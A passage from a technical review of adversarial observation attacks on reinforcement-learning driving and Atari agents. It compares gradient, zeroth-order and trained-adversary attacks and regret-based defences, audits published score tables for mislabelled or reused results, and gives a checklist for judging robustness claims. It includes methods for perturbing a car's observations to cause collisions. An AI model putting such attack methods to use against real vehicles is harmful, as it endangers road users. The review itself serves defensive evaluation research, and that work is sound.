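However, the figures don't fit the default reward. If half the attacked episodes ended without a crash, those alone should have brought the average to at least 13.3, not 5.87. Either the reward settings must have differed, or "collision rate" must mean something other than the share of episodes with a crash. The result is still good evidence that a highway DQN can be fragile, but not of how fragile it is at a given budget.

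The ensemble defence averages three corrected versions of the observation. Its scores probably overstate its robustness, because the attack computes its gradient on the DQN alone. An attacker with white-box access to the defence as well could compute the gradient through the autoencoder and the other corrections. The formula for the random-noise component also clips inputs to between 0 and 1, although real observations can contain negative entries. If implemented as written, it would make every slower car appear to match the agent's speed.

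### Attacks without gradients

Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, attacked highway-env agents without access to their weights. A zeroth-order attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It adds a small random change μu to the observation, measures how much the loss changes and repeats this for several directions:

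g ≈ Σ [ L(x + μu) − L(x) ] / μ · u

The attack then takes a step using only the signs of g, as PGD does, and runs for up to 100 iterations per decision. Most of the successful attacks needed fewer than 50.

The loss pulled the DQN towards "accelerate" at every decision, so that it would stop changing lanes and hit the car ahead. The attack pushed a DDPG agent, which controls steering and acceleration directly, towards full throttle and a right turn. A second term in the loss kept the perturbation small but set no hard limit. The team tuned the attack to keep the distortion within about 0.2, which they describe as a 10% deviation. If 0.2 is the largest change to one entry, then with their ±100 m range a position could be off by 20 m, far more than 10% of the distance to a nearby car.

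| Mean return over 100 episodes | DQN | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no attack | 310.58 | 232.78 |
| Original agent, attacked | 108.22 | 45.44 |
| After adversarial training, attacked | 111.08 | 62.40 |
| After adversarial training, no attack | 149.33 | 91.22 |

The attack reduced the DQN's return by 65% and the DDPG agent's by 80%. Adversarial training raised the DQN's return under attack by less than three points and cut its clean return by more than half. Simple adversarial training failed in much the same way on Atari.

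These episodes could earn up to 450 points, at one point per decision, so an attacked DQN survived at least 108 decisions on average. If its crash risk was the same at every decision, at most about 31% of episodes would have crashed within 40 decisions, the length of a default highway-v0 episode. Crashes would have shortened default episodes by at most 16% on average. An attack that looks severe over 450 decisions could therefore look mild in a default episode. The paper reports no collision rates to check this against.

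### Evidence from other driving simulators

The first attacks on driving DQNs perturbed camera images. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) attacked a DQN in the racing simulator TORCS at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. They split the reward into progress and collision parts, which shows whether an attack slows the car or crashes it. A neural network trained to produce harmful perturbations caused many crashes and did more damage than FGSM.

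Without access to the network's weights, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient one pixel at a time needs two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for an 84 × 84 image. In tests with a perturbation budget of 0.05, sampling mainly around pixels with large gradients cut this to between about 1,200 and 6,000 queries and did similar damage. A table of 25 numbers would take only 50 queries even without this sampling, so keeping the weights secret protects a driving agent with table inputs much less than one with image inputs.

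Several recent studies use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. One of them, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), tested agents making a left turn. Without an attack, its method and ordinary PPO both succeeded in every episode. Under attack with a budget of 0.07, its method succeeded 61.33% of the time, compared with 38.67% for the strongest alternative. These agents are not Q-networks, their inputs may have different scales, and a left turn across traffic leaves less room for error than following a straight road. Still, the result makes it unlikely that using only a few numbers as input is enough to make a driving agent robust.

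Other attacks are designed to cause collisions. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) perturbs a car's observations at moments chosen to make it collide during a left turn or a merge. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains an attacker to cause collisions by coordinating perturbations over several steps. PGD and MAD are not designed to cause collisions, so a low collision rate under either is weaker evidence of safety than a low rate under an attacker trained to cause them.

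### Running a driving test

A driving test should start with agents that can't be attacked because they ignore their observations. The evaluator runs one car that always chooses "slower" and another that always chooses "idle", in the same traffic as the trained agent. If the trained agent's return is no higher than theirs, its score under attack is weak evidence of robustness. The evaluator can also quickly check whether the trained agent uses its observations by replacing them with observations from a different episode. If its return and collision rate stay the same, it isn't using them.

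Random noise is a useful comparison because it shows what an ordinary sensor fault might do. *REINS* (2026), a study of highway trajectory planners, scaled the noise to each variable's standard deviation. At 10% noise, the collision rate rose from 5.67% to 8.14% for its own planner and from 12.83% to 19.87% for the strongest competitor. These planners aren't Q-networks, but the same scaling works for any vehicle table.

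Clean and attacked runs should use the same seeds so that each pair of episodes begins with the same traffic. RoAd-RL does this by computing each episode's seed from the experiment seed and the episode number. For every episode, the evaluator should record the return, the average speed, and whether and at which decision the car crashed. The report should also give the episode length, decision frequency, reward settings and feature ranges. Belaire and colleagues used PGD at 3/255 on four highway-env tasks, and their scores can be compared only with scores obtained under the same settings.

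Measuring collision rates often takes more episodes than measuring returns. If an agent completes 120 episodes without a crash, its true collision rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 10% takes about 190 episodes per condition. Longer episodes help too because they give an agent more chances to make a dangerous mistake. They also make the return more sensitive to crashes, because a car that crashes early loses more of its possible reward.

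## Comparing PGD and MAD scores across robustness methods and papers

A PGD score and a MAD score can differ because the attacks differ, or because the agents, budgets or test conditions do. Separating these causes requires running both attacks in the same test, on the same agents and at the same budget, and few papers have done this with Q-networks.

### Both attacks on the same agents

Qiaoben and colleagues came close to such a test. They chose one budget for each Atari game and ran every gradient attack twice, once with one FGSM step and once with ten PGD steps. The table shows their DQN scores as FGSM/PGD.

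| Attack | Qbert | Pong | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| None | 9,402 | 20.5 | 509 | 2,252 |
| Random noise | 7,380 | 19.9 | 217 | 976 |
| Critic | 193 / 158 | −19.0 / −19.7 | 101 / 96 | 134 / 150 |
| Cross-entropy | 275 / 210 | −20.6 / −21.0 | 80 / 172 | 189 / 211 |
| KL divergence | 246 / 238 | −18.3 / −20.9 | 111 / 190 | 451 / 526 |
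| Two-stage | 194 / 14 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 47 / 0 | 308 / 7 |

Most papers call the cross-entropy attack PGD, and the KL attack is MAD. The critic attack, adapted from Pattanaik and colleagues, uses the agent's Q-values to steer it towards low-value actions. The budgets limit the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. Judging by the formula for the PGD step, ε is the root-mean-square change per input, about 1 grey level in Pong and 3.6 in BeamRider.

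With only five episodes per score, chance could explain many of the gaps. In Qbert, the agent scored 210 points under ten-step PGD with cross-entropy and 238 with KL, but this 28-point difference has a standard error of about 105. The 315-point gap in BeamRider is much clearer, with a standard error of about 40.

In Space Invaders, neither ten-step attack was clearly more damaging than random noise. The agent scored 172 and 190 under the attacks and 217 under noise. Single-step attacks did more damage with either loss, so the PGD steps may have been too small. The same may be true in the driving library, where FGSM also did more damage than PGD.

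The same team attacked agents trained with A2C, a relative of A3C that also learns action probabilities directly. The KL attack can use those probabilities without a softmax over Q-values. In BeamRider, the A2C agent scored 15,222 without an attack, 416 under cross-entropy and 586 under KL. Cross-entropy was also the stronger attack on the DQN, so the softmax is probably not the only reason KL is weaker on that agent. But the choice of attack hardly matters for the A2C agent, since both removed at least 96% of its score.

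Which attack is stronger also depends on the task. The critic attack did more damage than the KL attack to the BeamRider DQN, but much less to a PPO agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot. That agent scored 5,861 without an attack, 5,071 under the critic attack and 1,648 under the KL attack.

Sun and colleagues ran the other controlled comparison for Q-networks, using RADIAL agents. PGD against the greedy action did more damage than MAD in both RoadRunner and BankHeist. The KL attack did not do clearly more damage to a DQN than cross-entropy with the same optimiser in either study.

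### Why the two-stage attack did better

An attacker who wants to lower the total return has to estimate what will happen after the current decision. The critic attack uses the victim's Q-values for this, which in effect assumes that the attack stops after one step. Qiaoben and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic because it underrates the attacker. For their two-stage attack, they assume that the agent will go on to behave as badly as possible, so the attack steers the victim towards the low-return second agent described earlier.

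If π⁻ is that agent's policy and π the victim's, the attack looks for

x = argmin over x in B(s) of KL( π(·|x) ‖ π⁻(·|s) )

In the earlier example of the slow exit and the junction, π⁻ and the victim choose the same action at the first decision, so the attack acts only at the junction.

The optimistic assumption can fail when the budget is too small to make the victim copy π⁻. The attack's strength also depends on the optimiser. With a single FGSM step, the two-stage attack left the BeamRider DQN with 308 points, more than the cross-entropy attack did, while ten steps reduced the score to 7. To limit the effect of luck in training, the team trained five versions of π⁻ and used the one whose attack gave the median result.

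### Defences based on regret and belief

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Roman Belaire, Arunesh Sinha and Pradeep Varakantham, ICLR 2025) has the only table that gives scores labelled PGD and MAD for robust agents on both Atari and highway-env. The table compares the paper's methods, A2B and A3B, with earlier ones, including RAD.

RAD trains agents to minimise regret, meaning the value they lose because an attacker alters their observations. Computing this exactly would require a search over every possible attacker, so Belaire and colleagues add up a simpler quantity at each step:

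δ(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ E[ δ(z′) ]

Here z is the observation, a is the agent's action, R is the reward, and N(z) is the set of true states that could have produced z. Suppose a car appears to be 12 m ahead. Speeding up would earn 0.9 if the gap is 12 m, but 0 if it is really 9 m and the agent crashes, so speeding up has a regret of 0.9 for this step. Braking earns 0.7 in both cases, so it has no regret.

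RAD has three versions. RAD-DRN learns the regret with a Q-network and uses another network to choose between the action with the highest value and the one with the lowest regret. RAD-PPO builds the regret into PPO, and RAD-CHT trains against a series of increasingly capable simulated attackers.

A2B and A3B replace the worst state in N(z) with a weighted average over possible true states. A2B, described earlier, gives more weight to states where the agent would have acted very differently. A3B also asks whether an attacker in state s would have produced this particular observation. It gives each candidate state the score

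score(s) = KL( π(s_o) ‖ π(s) ) / KL( π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s) )

where s_o is the observation the agent received and ν(s) is the observation an attacker would have chosen in state s. The weights are a softmax of these scores. Suppose the observation changes the agent's action distribution by 0.9 from one candidate state, where the best attack would have achieved 1.0, and by 0.2 from another, where the best attack would have achieved 2.0. The scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the weights are 69% and 31%. If ν finds the best attack, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no state can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

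### The published scores

Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the returns under the attacks labelled MAD and PGD. CARRL, which Everett, Lütjens and How introduced in 2020, takes the action whose lowest possible Q-value is highest.

| Agent | highway-fast | merge | roundabout | intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.8 → 13.63 / 15.21 | 14.94 → 10.2 / 10.42 | 10.33 → 7.41 / 3.92 | 9.26 → 3.62 / 6.75 |
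| CARRL | 24.4 → 4.86 / 12.43 | 12.6 → 12.6 / 12.02 | 9.75 → 9.75 / 5.92 | 8.0 → 7.5 / 9.0 |
| RADIAL | 28.55 → 2.42 / 14.97 | 14.86 → 11.29 / 11.04 | 10.29 → 5.33 / 8.77 | 10.0 → 2.4 / 9.61 |
| WocaR | 21.49 → 6.15 / 6.19 | 14.91 → 12.01 / 11.71 | 6.75 → 6.05 / 6.48 | 10.0 → 9.47 / 3.26 |
| RAD | 21.01 → 20.59 / 20.02 | 13.91 → 13.90 / 11.72 | 9.22 → 8.98 / 9.11 | 9.85 → 9.71 / 9.62 |
| A2B | 24.8 → 23.11 / 20.8 | 14.91 → 14.23 / 12.92 | 10.5 → 10.1 / 10.0 | 10.0 → 10.0 / 9.88 |
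| A3B | 23.8 → 23.21 / 22.61 | 14.91 → 14.88 / 14.89 | 10.5 → 10.33 / 10.18 | 10.0 → 9.68 / 9.88 |

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 → −20 / −19 | 29 → 4 / 2 | 1,350 → 680 / 0 | 42,970 → 18,309 / 10,003 |
| CARRL | 13 → 11 / 6 | 18.5 → 19.1 / 15.4 | 849 → 830 / 790 | 26,510 → 24,480 / 22,100 |
| RADIAL | 21 → 11 / 21 | 33.2 → 29.0 / 24.0 | 1,349 → 997 / 1,130 | 44,501 → 23,119 / 24,300 |
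| WocaR | 21 → 18.7 / 20 | 31.2 → 19.8 / 28.1 | 1,220 → 1,207 / 1,154 | 44,156 → 25,570 / 12,750 |
| RAD | 21 → 14 / 14 | 33.2 → 30.0 / 27.7 | 1,340 → 1,170 / 1,211 | 42,900 → 29,090 / 27,150 |
| A2B | 21 → 20.1 / 21 | 33.2 → 30.1 / 30.8 | 1,350 → 1,230 / 1,240 | 44,050 → 38,205 / 40,015 |

A3B did slightly better than A2B in most of these games. In RoadRunner, for example, it scored 41,001 and 42,645 under the two attacks.

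The ranking of several older methods depends on the attack. On intersection, WocaR scores 9.47 under the attack labelled MAD and 3.26 under PGD, while RADIAL scores 2.4 and 9.61. On highway-fast, RADIAL drops to 2.42 in the MAD column but scores 14.97 under PGD. Taken at face value, these results would mean that some defences resist PGD but not MAD, and others the opposite.

### Tracing the columns to an earlier paper

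Most of these scores had already appeared, under a different label, in the 2024 RAD paper by Belaire and colleagues. The tables give 48 mean returns under attack for CARRL, RADIAL and WocaR across eight tasks and two attacks, and all 48 match the RAD paper to the last digit. The 16 returns for RAD match that paper's results for RAD-PPO on the driving tasks and RAD-DRN on Atari. For PPO, 14 of the 16 returns match.

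An earlier version, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same highway and Atari scores under the same labels as the 2024 paper. The later paper describes the tests differently:

| | 2023 and 2024 papers | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, driving and Atari | "WC Policy", a trained adversary | MAD, ε = 0.15 |
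| PGD budget, driving | 3/255 (about 0.012) | 0.1 |
| PGD budget, Atari | 5/255 (about 0.020) | 0.1 |
| First attack, simulated robots | MAD, ε = 0.15 | MAD, ε = 0.15 |
| PGD budget, simulated robots | 5/255 | 0.1 |

Separate runs would almost never agree this closely, so the two sets of tables very probably report the same runs. If so, the two descriptions of them can't both be right. A change of units doesn't explain the different PGD budgets, because 3/255 and 5/255 both became 0.1.

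On these eight tasks, only four means differ between the papers, all for PPO. Its clean return rises from 22.8 to 24.8 on highway-fast and from 11.08 to 14.94 on merge. On roundabout, its returns under attack fall from 9.23 to 7.41 and from 9.09 to 3.92. The ± values for these four means are the same in both papers. Another table in the 2025 paper gives a third clean return for PPO on highway-fast, 28.8, again with ±5.42.

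Other evidence favours the older labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL with ten-step PGD at 5/255 and measured 21 in Pong, 29.1 in Freeway, 1,183 in BankHeist and 23,820 in RoadRunner. The disputed PGD scores are 21, 24.0, 1,130 and 24,300. RADIAL's RoadRunner score already falls steeply between 3/255 and 5/255, so a score of 24,300 at a budget of 0.1, about five times as large, would be surprising.

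The 2025 paper is also ambiguous about the other attack. Besides the "reward-based" label discussed earlier, it uses the phrase "reward-minimizing policy adversaries", which describes a trained adversary better than MAD.

There are no earlier A2B and A3B scores to compare with. If these agents faced the same attacks as the others, the scores within each column are still comparable, and only the column's heading is wrong. If they faced MAD at 0.15 and PGD at 0.1 as stated, they were tested differently from the older agents. Rerunning a few agents under both attacks with the released code could show which is the case.

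### What the worst-case policy adversary does

The adversary behind the older scores is a Q-network that observes the true state and chooses one perturbation from a fixed set, with one output for each option. Its reward is higher when the victim's return is lower, and because it is trained by Q-learning, it can learn to do less damage now in order to do more later. MAD neither optimizes for a lower return nor learns to make this trade-off.

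The perturbations also differ. Belaire and colleagues let the adversary slightly change a nearby vehicle's position on the driving tasks and apply the picture shifts described earlier on Atari. These shifts can change a pixel by far more than 0.15, so many lie outside the set that MAD would search. The adversary could act at every step during training, but only at every second or fifth decision during testing.

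The "worst-case" attack is weaker than its name implies. Each adversary trained for only 10,000 frames, at a learning rate of 0.05, 100 times the rate used for RAD-DRN. The paper's justification for such short training is that the adversary's task is simple. But a high score could mean either that the agent is robust or that its adversary didn't learn. CARRL's return, for example, is exactly the same with and without the adversary on merge (12.6) and roundabout (9.75).

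If the older labels are correct, the reversals on highway-fast and intersection come from comparing a trained adversary with a gradient attack, so they can't show how RADIAL or WocaR would score under MAD.

The MAD label is undisputed only on the simulated robots, where all the agents use PPO. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a RADIAL agent scored 2,401 under MAD and 3,070 under PGD, while an ordinary PPO agent scored 970 under MAD and 36 under PGD. These scores still don't isolate the effect of the attack, because the two attacks had different budgets.

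### The missing DQN row

The 2025 paper describes the driving agents inconsistently. The description of the experiments and one table caption call them PPO agents, but the caption of a longer table with the same scores calls them DQNs. The RAD paper suggests that the table includes both PPO and DQN agents. Belaire and colleagues used the DQN versions of RADIAL and WocaR for tasks with discrete actions, and they class CARRL as a value-based method like DQN. The rows labelled PPO and RAD match their PPO and RAD-PPO agents.

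On Atari, the 2025 caption describes every agent as a DQN, yet the row for the undefended agent is labelled PPO and matches the PPO row in the RAD paper. The table therefore has no ordinary DQN to compare with the robust ones. The RAD paper does have one:

| Task | No attack | Trained adversary | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway-fast | 24.91 | 3.68 | 15.71 |
| merge | 14.83 | 6.97 | 10.82 |
| roundabout | 9.55 | 8.97 | 9.01 |
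| intersection | 9.9 | 1.31 | 8.61 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 2 |
| BankHeist | 1,325 | 0 | 0.4 |
| RoadRunner | 43,380 | 1,193 | 3,940 |

On Atari, the ordinary DQN loses almost all of its score under both attacks, so the robust agents' scores show a real benefit. On the driving tasks, however, RADIAL scores about the same as the ordinary DQN. On highway-fast, it scores 2.42 and 14.97, slightly less than the DQN under each attack. On intersection, it scores 2.4 and 9.61, close to the DQN's 1.31 and 8.61. An undefended DQN therefore shows the same unusual pattern as RADIAL, and RADIAL's training seems to have given it little protection on these two tasks. WocaR protects well against the trained adversary on intersection but does much worse than an ordinary DQN under PGD.

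On roundabout, the ordinary DQN keeps more than 90% of its return under both attacks. A good score there says little about a defence.

The choice of RAD agent also affects the Atari comparison. In BankHeist, RAD-PPO scored 1,301 and 1,335, more than both RAD-DRN (1,170 and 1,211) and A2B (1,230 and 1,240). It makes sense to leave RAD-PPO out of a table of DQNs, but that table is then not evidence that A2B outperforms every version of RAD.

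### Scores copied from other papers

The 2025 paper takes its Atari scores for CAR-DQN from the original publication, which it says used PGD at ε = 0.02, a fifth of the budget stated for the other agents. But the copied scores match those that Li and colleagues reported at 1/255 (about 0.004), not at 5/255 (about 0.02).

The row also seems to combine two agents. The Freeway score of 33.7 and the RoadRunner score of 43,286 belong to the CAR-DQN trained with PGD, but the BankHeist score of 1,347 fits the agent trained with bounds. Comparing this row with A3B's would give CAR-DQN the advantage of a much smaller budget.

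A paper can also copy a score into the wrong column. In one table on whether remembering earlier observations helps A3B, the PPO agent's return under PGD on HalfCheetah is 5,620 ± 29. Elsewhere in the same paper, 5,620 ± 29 is the agent's clean return on a different robot, Ant, and its HalfCheetah return under PGD is −27.

### How uncertain the scores are

The ordinary DQN's return under PGD on highway-fast is 15.71 ± 13. How precise this is depends on what the 13 measures.

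Belaire and colleagues ran each test ten times for each of 50 random seeds, making 500 episodes. If 13 is the standard deviation of 500 independent episodes, the standard error of the mean is

13 / √500 ≈ 0.6

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14.6 to 16.8. If the ten runs with each seed were identical, there would be only 50 independent episodes and the standard error would be 1.8.

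The 2025 paper describes its scores as averages over five trained policies with 50 episodes each, although many of them are the same scores. If 13 were the standard deviation among the averages of five trained agents, the standard error would be

13 / √5 ≈ 5.8

and the 95% interval, which is wider for such a small sample, would run from about −0.4 to 31.8. The first calculation applies to one trained network. The second also covers the differences between training runs, so it is the relevant one for judging a training method.

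Under PGD on highway-fast, A3B scores 22.61 ± 14.1 and RAD scores 20.02 ± 0.01, a difference of 2.6 points. If A3B's spread is over 250 independent episodes, the standard error of its mean is 0.9 and its lead is fairly convincing. If the spread is over five agents, the standard error is 6.3 and the lead could easily be due to chance.

If the ± values are standard deviations of the returns, some episodes must have had large negative returns, probably because crashes were penalized more heavily than they are by default. Under the default settings, a highway-fast return lies between 0 and 30, so returns with a mean of m can't have a standard deviation above √(m(30 − m)). For A3B's mean of 22.61, the limit is 12.9, but the table gives 14.1. For the ordinary DQN's mean of 3.68 under the trained adversary, the limit is 9.8, but the RAD paper gives 35.41. A heavier crash penalty would also help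 explain RADIAL's puzzlingly low score under the strategically timed attack.

A high score under attack may also reflect slow driving. With the default reward, a car that drives at 20 m/s in a random lane and never crashes earns 21.0 on highway-fast. RAD-PPO earns 21.01 without an attack, 20.59 under the trained adversary and 20.02 under PGD. RADIAL earns 28.55 without an attack, which would require driving close to 30 m/s with the default reward, leaving less time to react when an observation is wrong. The reward was probably not the default, so RAD-PPO's match with 21.0 may be a coincidence. The earlier test against a car that always chooses "slower" would settle whether it is. Cautious driving is a legitimate defence, and Belaire and colleagues expect regret to encourage it.

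### How to judge a robustness table

A reader can check most tables of PGD and MAD scores in the following order:

1. Look up each attack in the description of the experiments, because the column heading may be wrong. For PGD, find the loss, steps and step size. For MAD on a Q-network, find the softmax temperature and how the attack leaves the clean observation.
2. Convert the budget into grey levels or metres, and note how many decisions the attacker may alter.
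3. Search earlier papers for the same scores. If the means and ± values match, use the attack and budget given in the earliest paper unless the later one explains the change.
4. Find an undefended agent of the same type. If it keeps most of its return, the test can't show that a defence works. If the table leaves it out, the paper that first reported the scores may include it.
5. Check that each attack does more damage than random noise of the same size.
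6. Find out how many agents the researchers trained and what the ± values measure, then calculate the standard error. Check that the spread is possible for the game's range of scores.
7. Compare agents only under the same attack, budget and test conditions. To rank them across several attacks, use each agent's lowest score, since an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

On highway-fast, the lowest scores in the RAD paper are 2.42 for RADIAL, 3.68 for the ordinary DQN, 4.86 for CARRL and 6.15 for WocaR. The RAD agents' lowest scores are 18.8 for RAD-DRN, 20.02 for RAD-PPO and 21.1 for RAD-CHT. This gap is large enough that the RAD agents lead regardless of which attack is called MAD, but it could still depend on how fast each agent drives.
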